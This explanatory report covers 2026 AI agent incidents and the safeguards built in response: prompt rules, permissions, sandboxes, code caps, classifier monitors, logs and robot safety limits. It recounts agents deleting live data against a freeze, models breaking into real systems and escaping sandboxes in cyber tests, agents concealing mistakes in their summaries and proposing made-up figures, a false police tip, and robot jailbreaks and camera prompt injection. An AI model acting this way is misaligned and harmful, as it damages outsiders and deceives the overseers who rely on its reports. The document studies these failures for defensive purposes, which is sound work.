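Nobody had asked the agent for the deletion, which violated an explicit freeze policy. It may have begun as a mistake. In the chat afterwards, the agent said it ran the command because of an empty query result, though such explanations can be wrong.

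The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and the harness still let the agent delete live data without a check. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones. If they had already been separate, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

### Tests that reached real systems

Most of the serious incidents disclosed in 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

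Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The context $c_t$ therefore contained a false statement about the state of the world $s_t$, which the models used to interpret what they observed.

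Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

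Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing it would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the machine had no connection to the exercise.

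Anthropic found these cases by searching its own transcripts in July, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it first managed to reach had noticed anything. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. SecurityWeek reports that the model in this incident never reasoned that it was in a simulation. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the approved exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%. The run ended when its computing budget ran out.

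In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models. It cited motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

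An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the later account. In the institute's own cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, again run without the usual cyber safeguards, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain those actions.

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved a stronger attack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their guardrails, left OpenAI's isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test's answers. Unlike Anthropic's models, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so the isolation failed. Hugging Face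 disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's August investigation concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying to understand the scoring program more than to steal the answers.

OpenAI's agents also breached a Medicare portal run by Services Australia in June 2026. The Mitiga executive lists the breach among training or evaluation incidents that reached outsiders, and says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. A delay that long means detection or reporting also failed, whatever first went wrong in the run.

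These results don't give a failure rate for products. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten are about one in 12. Much of that nearly two-thousandfold difference must come from the set-up. The tasks told the models to attack something, and the safeguards that normally block such attacks were off. Anthropic says its released safeguards would have stopped the behaviour in its own incidents, which is plausible but is the company's own judgement.

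### Failures on ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers cases outside hacking tests, which reward a model for getting past obstacles. The company considers these cases much less severe, with minimal real-world effects. The table draws on details from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The last column is an interpretation.

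| Model and task | Boundary crossed | Weak link in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: do calculations with a university's online tool | Ran commands on the university's server | Reasoning: treated an error as an obstacle to get around |
| Unreleased model: fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form | Observation: lost the practice copy and used the real page |
| Haiku 4.5: fill in a form but stop before submitting it | Submitted it several times | Reasoning: expected another confirmation page |
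| Haiku 4.5: invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages | Sent police a false tip about a homicide | Context: no instruction about submitting forms |
| Mythos 5: get data from two public agencies | Reached data that the agencies charge for | Reasoning: treated a fee as an obstacle to get around |

Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The form that Haiku 4.5 submitted too early looks more like a mistake, but it still crossed an explicit limit. The line between a mistake and an uninstructed action therefore isn't always clear, and a developer can't settle it by asking what the model intended.

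The police tip is the clearest example of incomplete instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the prompt, which told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These rules did not cover submitting an ordinary form. Claude wrote in the tip that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. The Philadelphia police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

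OpenAI published six reports of safety incidents in September. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes agents that uploaded files to public internet services without the user's permission, and others that passed messages between training runs that should have been independent. In another case, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their own working summaries to conceal mistakes. One that failed to find some historical figures proposed inventing plausible ones and telling the user only if asked.

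OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a summary can do lasting damage because the agent works from it after compaction, following an instruction that came from neither its operator nor an attacker.

OpenAI warns that its six cases don't measure how often this behaviour occurs. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes tens of thousands of episodes under review at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside research groups. That total doesn't measure frequency either, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones and combines real use with tests, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes have caused no known harm.

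### Instructions, permissions and isolation

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest guardrail to add, but its wording matters. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no access and then finds a connection may infer that whatever it reaches is simulated. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when there is a connection. Testers should also state which targets and actions are in scope.

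But an instruction only makes an action more or less likely. The model may omit the instruction from a summary, produce reasoning that justifies ignoring it, or give more weight to an attacker's text. The person who wrote the instruction may also have left something out, as in the police case.

Least privilege instead limits what an agent can do by giving it access only to the data and tools its task needs. The refund agent would have access to the current customer's orders, but not to other customers' orders or the accounts system. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released guidance on adopting agents. TechInformed reports that it advises operators to tie each agent's identity to an authorised role and refuse any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register. The shop could then cut off the refund agent without changing anyone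 else's password.

Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, removing an agent's refund tool would prevent it from paying honest claims as well as false ones.

Isolation places a boundary around everything the agent runs, such as a sandbox, which is a separate computing environment with few or no connections to other systems. For cyber tests, Anthropic advises allowing only the connection to the model itself, keeping the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and verifying the configuration before every test. The October practices go further and recommend building controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and flaws. The Hugging Face breach makes this a sensible assumption for the strongest models.

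Many useful agents can't work in complete isolation. The refund agent needs a key to the payment service, and once it has one, shutting down its own computer may not be enough to contain it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this concern from a NIST workshop in May, where participants discussed containing an agent by revoking its credentials (its passwords and keys).

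Isolation also leaves some work undone. Anthropic cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations in October until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. It stopped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

### A refund cap the model can't change

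Suppose the shop wants to limit how much the agent can pay out. It could write "Never refund more than the customer paid" in the prompt. Or it could have the harness run a few lines of code before every refund:

```python
def check_refund(order, amount):        # amounts in pence
    if order.refunded + amount > order.paid:
        return "refuse"
    if order.refunded + amount > 5000:
        return "ask staff"
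    if refunded_today() + amount > 100000:
        return "refuse"
    return "pay"
```

The code blocks any refund that would take total refunds above what the customer paid. It sends an order to staff if refunds on it would exceed £50, and it blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £1,000. Neither customer messages nor the model's reasoning can change these limits.

The limits apply to totals because an agent can split a payment. If a coffee machine cost £120 and the cap applied only to single refunds, the agent could pay £40 three times without anyone's approval. The code above sends the second £40 refund to staff for approval. The harness also has to process refunds one at a time, since two subagents could otherwise both pass the check before either payment appeared in the total. The cap works only if the refund tool is the agent's only way to pay. An agent could get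 around it by using the staff password in the order notes, or by editing the price on an order if it had permission to do so.

The code can't verify whether the kettle was cracked, so an agent that accepted every false claim could pay 23 refunds of £42 in a day without reaching the limit. The cap limits the total loss to the daily limit times the number of days before someone notices. If the shop compares refunds with returned goods every week, it can lose at most £7,000. If an error goes unnoticed for 72 days, as the police tip did, it can lose £72,000.

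A tight cap also blocks legitimate work. If the shop recalls a kettle and owes 200 buyers £42 each, the agent would need nine days to pay the full £8,400. Someone has to raise the cap for the recall and remember to lower it afterwards.

### Checks by a second model or a person

A rule works for anything that code can check against a record. For many actions, the decision depends on context, so a harness can have a second model read the proposed action and decide whether to allow it. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

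Anthropic tested its newer blocking tools for web access on the cases in its October report, and the tools stopped every case. This is a reasonable minimum but weak evidence about future cases, because the company already knew what it was trying to catch.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces many of the requests for a user's approval. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

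The consequences depend on how common bad actions are. Suppose the refund agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month, of which 50 are wrong. A check with the same error rates would stop about 41 of the wrong refunds and let 9 through. It would also block about 40 correct ones, so roughly half of the refunds it blocked would be correct.

A false alarm becomes more likely as a task gets longer. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the five tool calls of the kettle run have a 2% chance of at least one wrongful block, while a run of 100 actions has a 33% chance. After a block, the agent may find another permitted way to finish the task, but a persistent agent may also look for a way around the guardrail. Stricter designs can reduce task completion further. In the test of CaMeL with an older model, the share of tasks completed fell by more than half.

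The second model can make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both read the same misleading text. The shop can reduce that risk by showing the second model only the proposed refund and the order record, not the customer's message or the agent's reasoning.

A person may notice what both models miss, but only by examining the request. Anthropic's March report also found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. This figure doesn't measure scrutiny, because most requests are probably fine and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users may still have been careless, as the figure is often taken to show. To measure scrutiny, the shop could mix 20 refunds it knows to be wrong into a week's requests. If staff approved eight of them, they would be missing 40% of the bad ones, whatever their overall approval rate.

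Anthropic found a similar weakness among its own specialists, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. If they see only "Refund £42 on order 4417?", they may approve it without much thought. Adding the delivery date, the seller's return period and the customer's photo makes the request slower to read but lets them check whether the refund is justified. Staff can't review every action this closely. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Approval therefore works best for a small number of actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as refunds above £50.

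### Logs and rollback

A log lets people find out what happened if it is complete and somebody reads it, but it doesn't prevent anything. In the Philadelphia case, Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, although the transcript had existed all along. The police, who learned of the tip on 7 October, called the delay "unacceptable".

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials have since told AI companies they must notify affected parties. The October practices themselves are voluntary. They also ask companies to share details of control incidents and near-misses with the government, and with the public as early as feasible.

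Nobody could have read 481 million transcripts by hand. Automated search eases that bottleneck, but it looks only for what its designers specify. Anthropic's July review covered internet access in cyber tests, so the reviewers would have had no reason to examine the police tip, which came from a different kind of task. The October practices suggest complementing such searches with canaries, which are decoys that no agent should touch, so that any contact raises an alarm. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists this alongside tests in which people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors.

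An agent must not be able to write or edit the log that others use to judge it. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers that a detector relied on, and other agents have reported refunds or test results that never existed. The Mitiga executive recommends relying on records kept by the system that receives the action. For the shop, this means checking the agent's reports against the payment service's list of refunds.

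Investigators may not find the cause of a failure even with a complete log, because rerunning the same case can produce a different result. They need the exact context at each step, the model version and the tool results, and may have to run the case many times.

Rollback restores an earlier state from a saved copy. It saved Lemkin's data, but it works only on systems that the operator controls. The shop can restore a deleted order from last night's backup, though it loses any changes made since. It can't restore a customer's privacy after sending her address to a stranger, or take back a tip that the police have already read. Restoring a database also doesn't reverse payments. If the refund on order 4417 had gone out after the backup, the restored record would show no refund, and the agent might pay it again.

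Recovery also includes preventing the failure from resuming. The three agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work before restarting an agent.

### Should the limits be outside the model?

The incidents give good reasons to enforce limits outside the model. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both had safety training, and both wrote down a reason to stop and then carried on. A payment limit in code applies whether or not the model draws the right conclusion. Shops, banks and hospitals also need to know the most an agent can cost them, and they can't get that figure from a probability of good behaviour.

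However, this argument can go too far, because the limits that failed in these cases were often outside the model too. The sandbox in Anthropic's tests had an open connection, and OpenAI's had an unknown flaw. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on that single layer. In the incident involving the internal research model, the isolation had failed and nobody was watching in real time. The model ended the attack on its own judgement, only after it had broken into a company's system but before anyone else acted.

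A deeper problem with external limits is that permitted steps can combine into a forbidden result. Suppose the refund agent may refund a damaged kettle, send a replacement, or give store credit, each within its own cap. If it does all three for one customer, every check passes, but the shop has compensated the customer three times for the same kettle. The shop can add a rule that allows only one remedy per order, but only if it has thought of this combination.

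Some combinations of permitted actions are harder to prohibit with a written rule. An agent might be allowed to read staff notes on an order and to write to the customer. The notes might record that the shop suspects fraud and is waiting for a courier's report. If the agent explains the delay by telling the customer what the investigators are waiting for, it has used only permitted tools on the right customer's order. A filter could block the word "fraud" but would miss a careful paraphrase, so the shop needs a model that can infer why the notes are there.

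Training can evidently make that judgement better or worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In tests where another model simulated the tools, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree. This supports investing in the model's conduct, but also shows how easily flawed training can spoil it. When Anthropic froze its production environments for a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game.

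Good judgement is also hard to verify. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses models that recognise a test and reason about what the tester wants. These models often respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't reliably show how often any one model will respect warnings in production.

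Anthropic concludes that alignment training alone may not be enough and that agents need several layers of safeguards. That is right, but the importance of each layer depends on the agent. The refund agent has only four tools, and code can check the most dangerous one against a database, so the shop can rely mostly on external limits and tolerate some poor judgement. A coding agent with a command line can do thousands of things that no rule anticipates, so its operator depends much more on the model's judgement and has more reason to keep the agent away from live data.

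An inexpensive way to make either kind of agent safer is to give it a tool that hands cases to staff, and to count using that tool as an acceptable outcome. Many of the uninstructed actions began when a model couldn't complete its task because a target was unreachable, a tool returned an error or a practice form was missing. Anthropic now advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, but a shop can't guarantee that for every claim. If the payment service is down, an agent with the handoff tool can refer the case to staff instead of searching the order notes for a password.

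## Agents that act in the physical world

Suppose the online shop installs a robot arm in its returns room. When the cracked kettle comes back in the post, the arm has to unpack it, judge whether it is broken, and put it on a shelf or in a recycling bin. The system runs the same loop as the refund agent, but four things change once its actions move objects.

The first is sensing. The order lookup returns £42 every time, but a camera gives only an estimate of where the kettle is, and glare from polished steel can shift it. If the gripper has 5 mm of clearance on each side of the handle and the estimate is off by 8 mm, the gripper knocks the kettle instead of gripping it.

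Timing also matters because the world can change while the model reasons, which the loop equations ignore. An order database mostly stays the same in that time, but a kettle may roll or a person may reach into the box. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre while a model takes two seconds to respond, but only 5 mm between updates of a controller that runs 100 times a second. Arunkumar and colleagues list slow video processing as the critical challenge for Magma, a model used in robotics, because reactive control requires faster responses.

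An agent also can't undo a physical action, such as dropping a kettle, by restoring a backup. Even a failed grasp changes the situation, since the next attempt may start with the kettle on its side. Physical errors can also do more harm than a wrong refund, which loses the shop money, because a wrong movement can injure a cleaner who has nothing to do with the task.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

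Robot builders usually split the work between a planner and a controller. The planner is a language model that reads the instruction and the camera images, calls software tools and decides on the next step. Each decision can take seconds. The controller carries out the step by sending motor commands many times a second. In recent robots the controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and a short instruction and outputs movements. It can correct a slipping grip without waiting for the planner.

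SayCan, a Google system from 2022, combined a language model's judgement with a robot's abilities in a very simple way. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as going to a table or picking up a sponge. A language model estimated how useful each skill $a$ would be as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far, $x$. A second network, trained on robot experience, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the current state $s$. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

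$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;p(\text{useful}\mid a,x)\;p(\text{success}\mid a,s)$$

Suppose someone tells a robot on the far side of the room to put the cracked kettle in the bin.

| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the kettle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Go to the table | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Once the robot reaches the table, its chance of picking up the kettle might rise to 0.80. That skill then scores 0.48 and becomes the next choice. The multiplication rules out steps that sound sensible but can't work yet. It has no term for harm, though, so a dangerous step that fits the instruction and is easy to perform scores well.

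Newer planners don't need a fixed list, because they can write instructions to the controller in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a planner that calls the action model as a tool, alongside digital tools such as web search. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of sorting objects into compost, recycling and rubbish. Put together, the two descriptions give a run like this:

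1. The planner searches the web for the local recycling rules.
2. It marks each object as a point in the camera image, and the robot's 3D sensors turn that point into a position in the room.
3. It compares the objects with the rules and makes a plan.
4. It sends the action model an instruction, such as "put the can in the recycling bin".
5. The action model splits this into movements of a few seconds each. It may also write out simple motions, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it produces motor commands.
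6. The planner checks from new images whether the step has succeeded, then sends the next instruction or changes the plan.

In tests of longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, the action model made considerably more progress when it first wrote out its motions in words. But the arm still acts on any error in step 1. If the search returns another town's rules, the arm can complete every movement and still put the waste in the wrong bin.

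Step 6 depends on the planner's judgement of its own progress. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner Google DeepMind released in July 2026, placed a task's progress in the correct fifth only 57.4% of the time. It was 91.3% accurate at identifying when an action should stop or was complete, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 cm in that time, so the planner's timing is far too imprecise for deciding when to brake, though it may be good enough for deciding when to start the next step.

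### From the laboratory bench to the factory

The controller's success depends heavily on the movement. With the July model, according to Innovation Post, the humanoid robot Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, probably because the thread has to line up first. It closed a bin bag in 44% of attempts. A pair of Franka arms with simple two-fingered grippers had an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion tasks.

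Google DeepMind announced a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the new version succeeded 30% to 100% more often than the previous one, depending on the type of task. If those are relative gains, a task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

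The more informative trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo robots took loose parts from bulk containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. A reasoning model followed the workflow, and the action model moved the arms and hands. How good the 96% success rate is depends on whether it applies to parts or trays. If it applies to each part and errors are independent, only 66% of ten-part trays would be entirely right. If it applies to whole trays, one in 25 needs correcting.

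UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, quotes two Google DeepMind robotics leaders on the work that remains. Kanishka Rao said the last 4% would be difficult, and Carolina Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks. The shop's returns room is closer to the second case because customers can send back anything the shop sells.

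Speed is another limit, partly because the new model runs on cloud servers, which delays each command. Rao said in July that robots were still slow because they had to stop and think about their next movements, according to XYZ.pl's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*. One remedy is to plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which ER 2 can do. Another is to run a smaller action model on the robot itself. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one that adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

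### Laboratories that run in a loop

An automated laboratory suits these agents better than a returns room does. Its instruments already accept commands, and the samples sit in known positions. The equipment handles everything that has to happen quickly, so the model can take minutes over each decision.

Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 at Carnegie Mellon University and published in 2023, was an early example. It searched the web for reaction conditions, read the equipment's documentation and wrote code that made a liquid-handling robot carry out two well-known types of reaction. When its code for a heating device was wrong, it looked up the manual and fixed the code. Chemical analysis found the intended products. People carried the sample plates between instruments but didn't make the decisions.

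OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated biology laboratories, reported a much larger experiment in February 2026. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells, in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, and code checked that the equipment could make them. Robots then mixed and measured the samples, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell to 40% below the best earlier result. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory protocols.

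The loop clearly worked, but the result covers only one protein, and 6,000 mixtures a round is a large search. Measuring how much the model's ideas contributed would require a comparison with a conventional optimisation program given the same number of mixtures.

### Models and people with the same robot

Butter-Bench, from October 2025, compares language models with people at controlling a robot. Andon Labs put the models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asked them to help deliver butter. The robot was deliberately simple so that the test would measure planning, spatial sense and social awareness more than dexterity. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%.

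Those models are more than a year old, and their successors can do considerably more. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), language models controlled a pair of robot arms on four tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. Without human scores for comparison, these results can't show how much of the gap in Butter-Bench has closed.

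Higher scores don't make the robots safe to be near. *LEASH* (2026) reports that tests of GPT-6 Astra on real robots led to unsafe actions and damaged hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a study of simulated robots in which controllers that succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The returns arm could put every kettle on the right shelf and still swing one through the space where staff walk. A test that checks only the final state, as many software benchmarks do, would miss this.

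### When a robot does what a chatbot would refuse

Language models normally refuse to help someone cause physical harm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven models five instructions, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. The instructions used ordinary wording, so in most tasks the model had to recognise the danger itself. The table shows the share of requests the models refused when the robot was simulated.

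| What the model does | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Describes in text what it would do as a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | 25% |
| Sees camera images and moves the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

Tests on a real robot gave similar results. Six models that moved the gripper refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the joint angles refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled the real robot.

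Errors in recognizing objects explain some of this. The two GPT Sol models tested on the real robot described a baby doll as a bag. But these errors can't explain everything, because the models also complied when they were given a list identifying the objects. For the can and two other household hazards, they refused 172 of 210 requests in text but none of the robot trials with the same list.

Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't carry over to action. Their evidence is strongest for these household hazards and weaker for stabbing the doll, which injures nobody. The robots sometimes refused that task more than the chatbots did. Both Claude models agreed to every text request from a user about the doll, yet the doll task drew the most refusals on the real robot. The study also used only one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task.

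The transcripts suggest that the models often didn't use relevant knowledge they had. In 174 runs where a model complied with the burner instruction, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited those dangers in text. Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. The models seem to check for danger once, at the start, and then focus on the movement.

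If that is right, one inexpensive remedy is to describe each planned step in words and have a model judge only its consequences before the arm moves. This is an inference from the table, not a tested result, and the remedy would fail whenever the robot's vision system had already misidentified a doll as a bag.

People can also deliberately make these robots act unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites attacks through spoken or written instructions that often had a 100% success rate, on machines including a four-legged robot. Other attacks use a form of prompt injection that places misleading text where the robot's camera will see it. A customer could try this on the returns arm by sticking a label reading "inspected, no fault" on the box.

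Training a robot to refuse can greatly reduce how often it carries out unsafe instructions. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a robot arm on five families of tasks, each with safe instructions and a matching unsafe one. After training on safe examples alone, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Adding examples of refusal cut the unsafe figure to 0.4%, while the safe figure was 47.4%. Five families are a narrow test, and the paper warns that a low rate of completed harm can also come from clumsiness. For example, an arm may start a dangerous task and fail only because it drops the object.

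Google reports similar progress on deliberate attacks, though reports differ on the figures. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* says Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick a robot into danger, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, on a set of 1,500 prompts. For that many prompts, the two Argon figures would mean about 8 or 18 successful attacks. Both figures come from the company's own benchmark, and the earlier results on prompt injection are a reason to wait for tests by attackers who adapt to the model before trusting either one.

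*LEASH* instead puts the protection around the planner, using safety gates and a safety policy shared by all planners. It tests them on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot, and reports that its measure of risk fell for every planner with no loss of task success. It also reports a "Human-Presence Gap" between simulation and the physical robot, so developers shouldn't rely on simulated safety tests alone.

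### Speed limits, force limits and stops

Factories had ways to protect people from robots long before language models existed. A fence keeps people away from the arm, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone enters. Where people and robots share a space, the controller can cap speed and force. Halving the arm's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. *Inspect Robots* used a simple software version of these limits, which replaces any command beyond the arms' operating range with the nearest permitted value.

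A safe stop has to work before a person reaches the arm. If the person and the arm move straight towards each other, the arm must start to react at a distance of at least

$$d=v_p\,(t_r+t_s)+v_a\,t_r+b$$

$v_p$ is the person's speed, $v_a$ is the arm's speed, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_s$ is the arm's stopping time, and $b$ is the distance the arm covers while braking. In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second stops in 0.3 seconds over 8 cm. If a sensor wired to the brakes reacts in 0.1 seconds, the required separation is 0.77 metres. If a language model takes two seconds to react, it is 4.76 metres, which is more than many returns rooms could spare.

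A language model therefore shouldn't be the only thing that can stop the arm. Google's planners can detect people nearby and stop the robot, and Parada describes ER 2 as the company's safest robotics model so far in this respect. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It can make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing the arm when a child is in the room, while a separate device handles the emergency stop.

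Existing standards cover much of the machinery. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) draws on ISO 10218-1:2025, which deals with broad physical hazards from robots, and ISO/TS 15066:2016, which gives early guidance on limiting power and force in robots that work beside people. Limits like these apply regardless of why a robot arm is moving, but they don't prevent harm caused by the task itself. A slow, gentle arm can still put a lithium battery in water or hand someone a kettle full of boiling water.

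Google's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can foresee that kind of harm. The 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, includes text scenarios that could lead to injury, images that test whether the model obeys physical constraints, and videos of danger developing. In an example on Google DeepMind's site, a model watching a video identifies a risk of electric shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is unsure.

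These tests cover knowledge that can't be built into a force limit, but a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the model moves an arm. The models in the burner test could explain the danger well in text. Google also used its own models to generate the written scenarios, pictures and videos, so the benchmark may leave out dangers that those models don't predict. Google reports a result closer to actual movement for Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to IT之家, a method that steers the robot's reasoning as it works raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

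The simplest arrangement for the shop is to put the arm in a fenced cell and cut its power when the gate opens. Staff can remove anything that contains a battery, a blade or liquid before the boxes go in. The planner then only has to choose between the shelf and the bin, and a person can check the bin before the recycling lorry comes.
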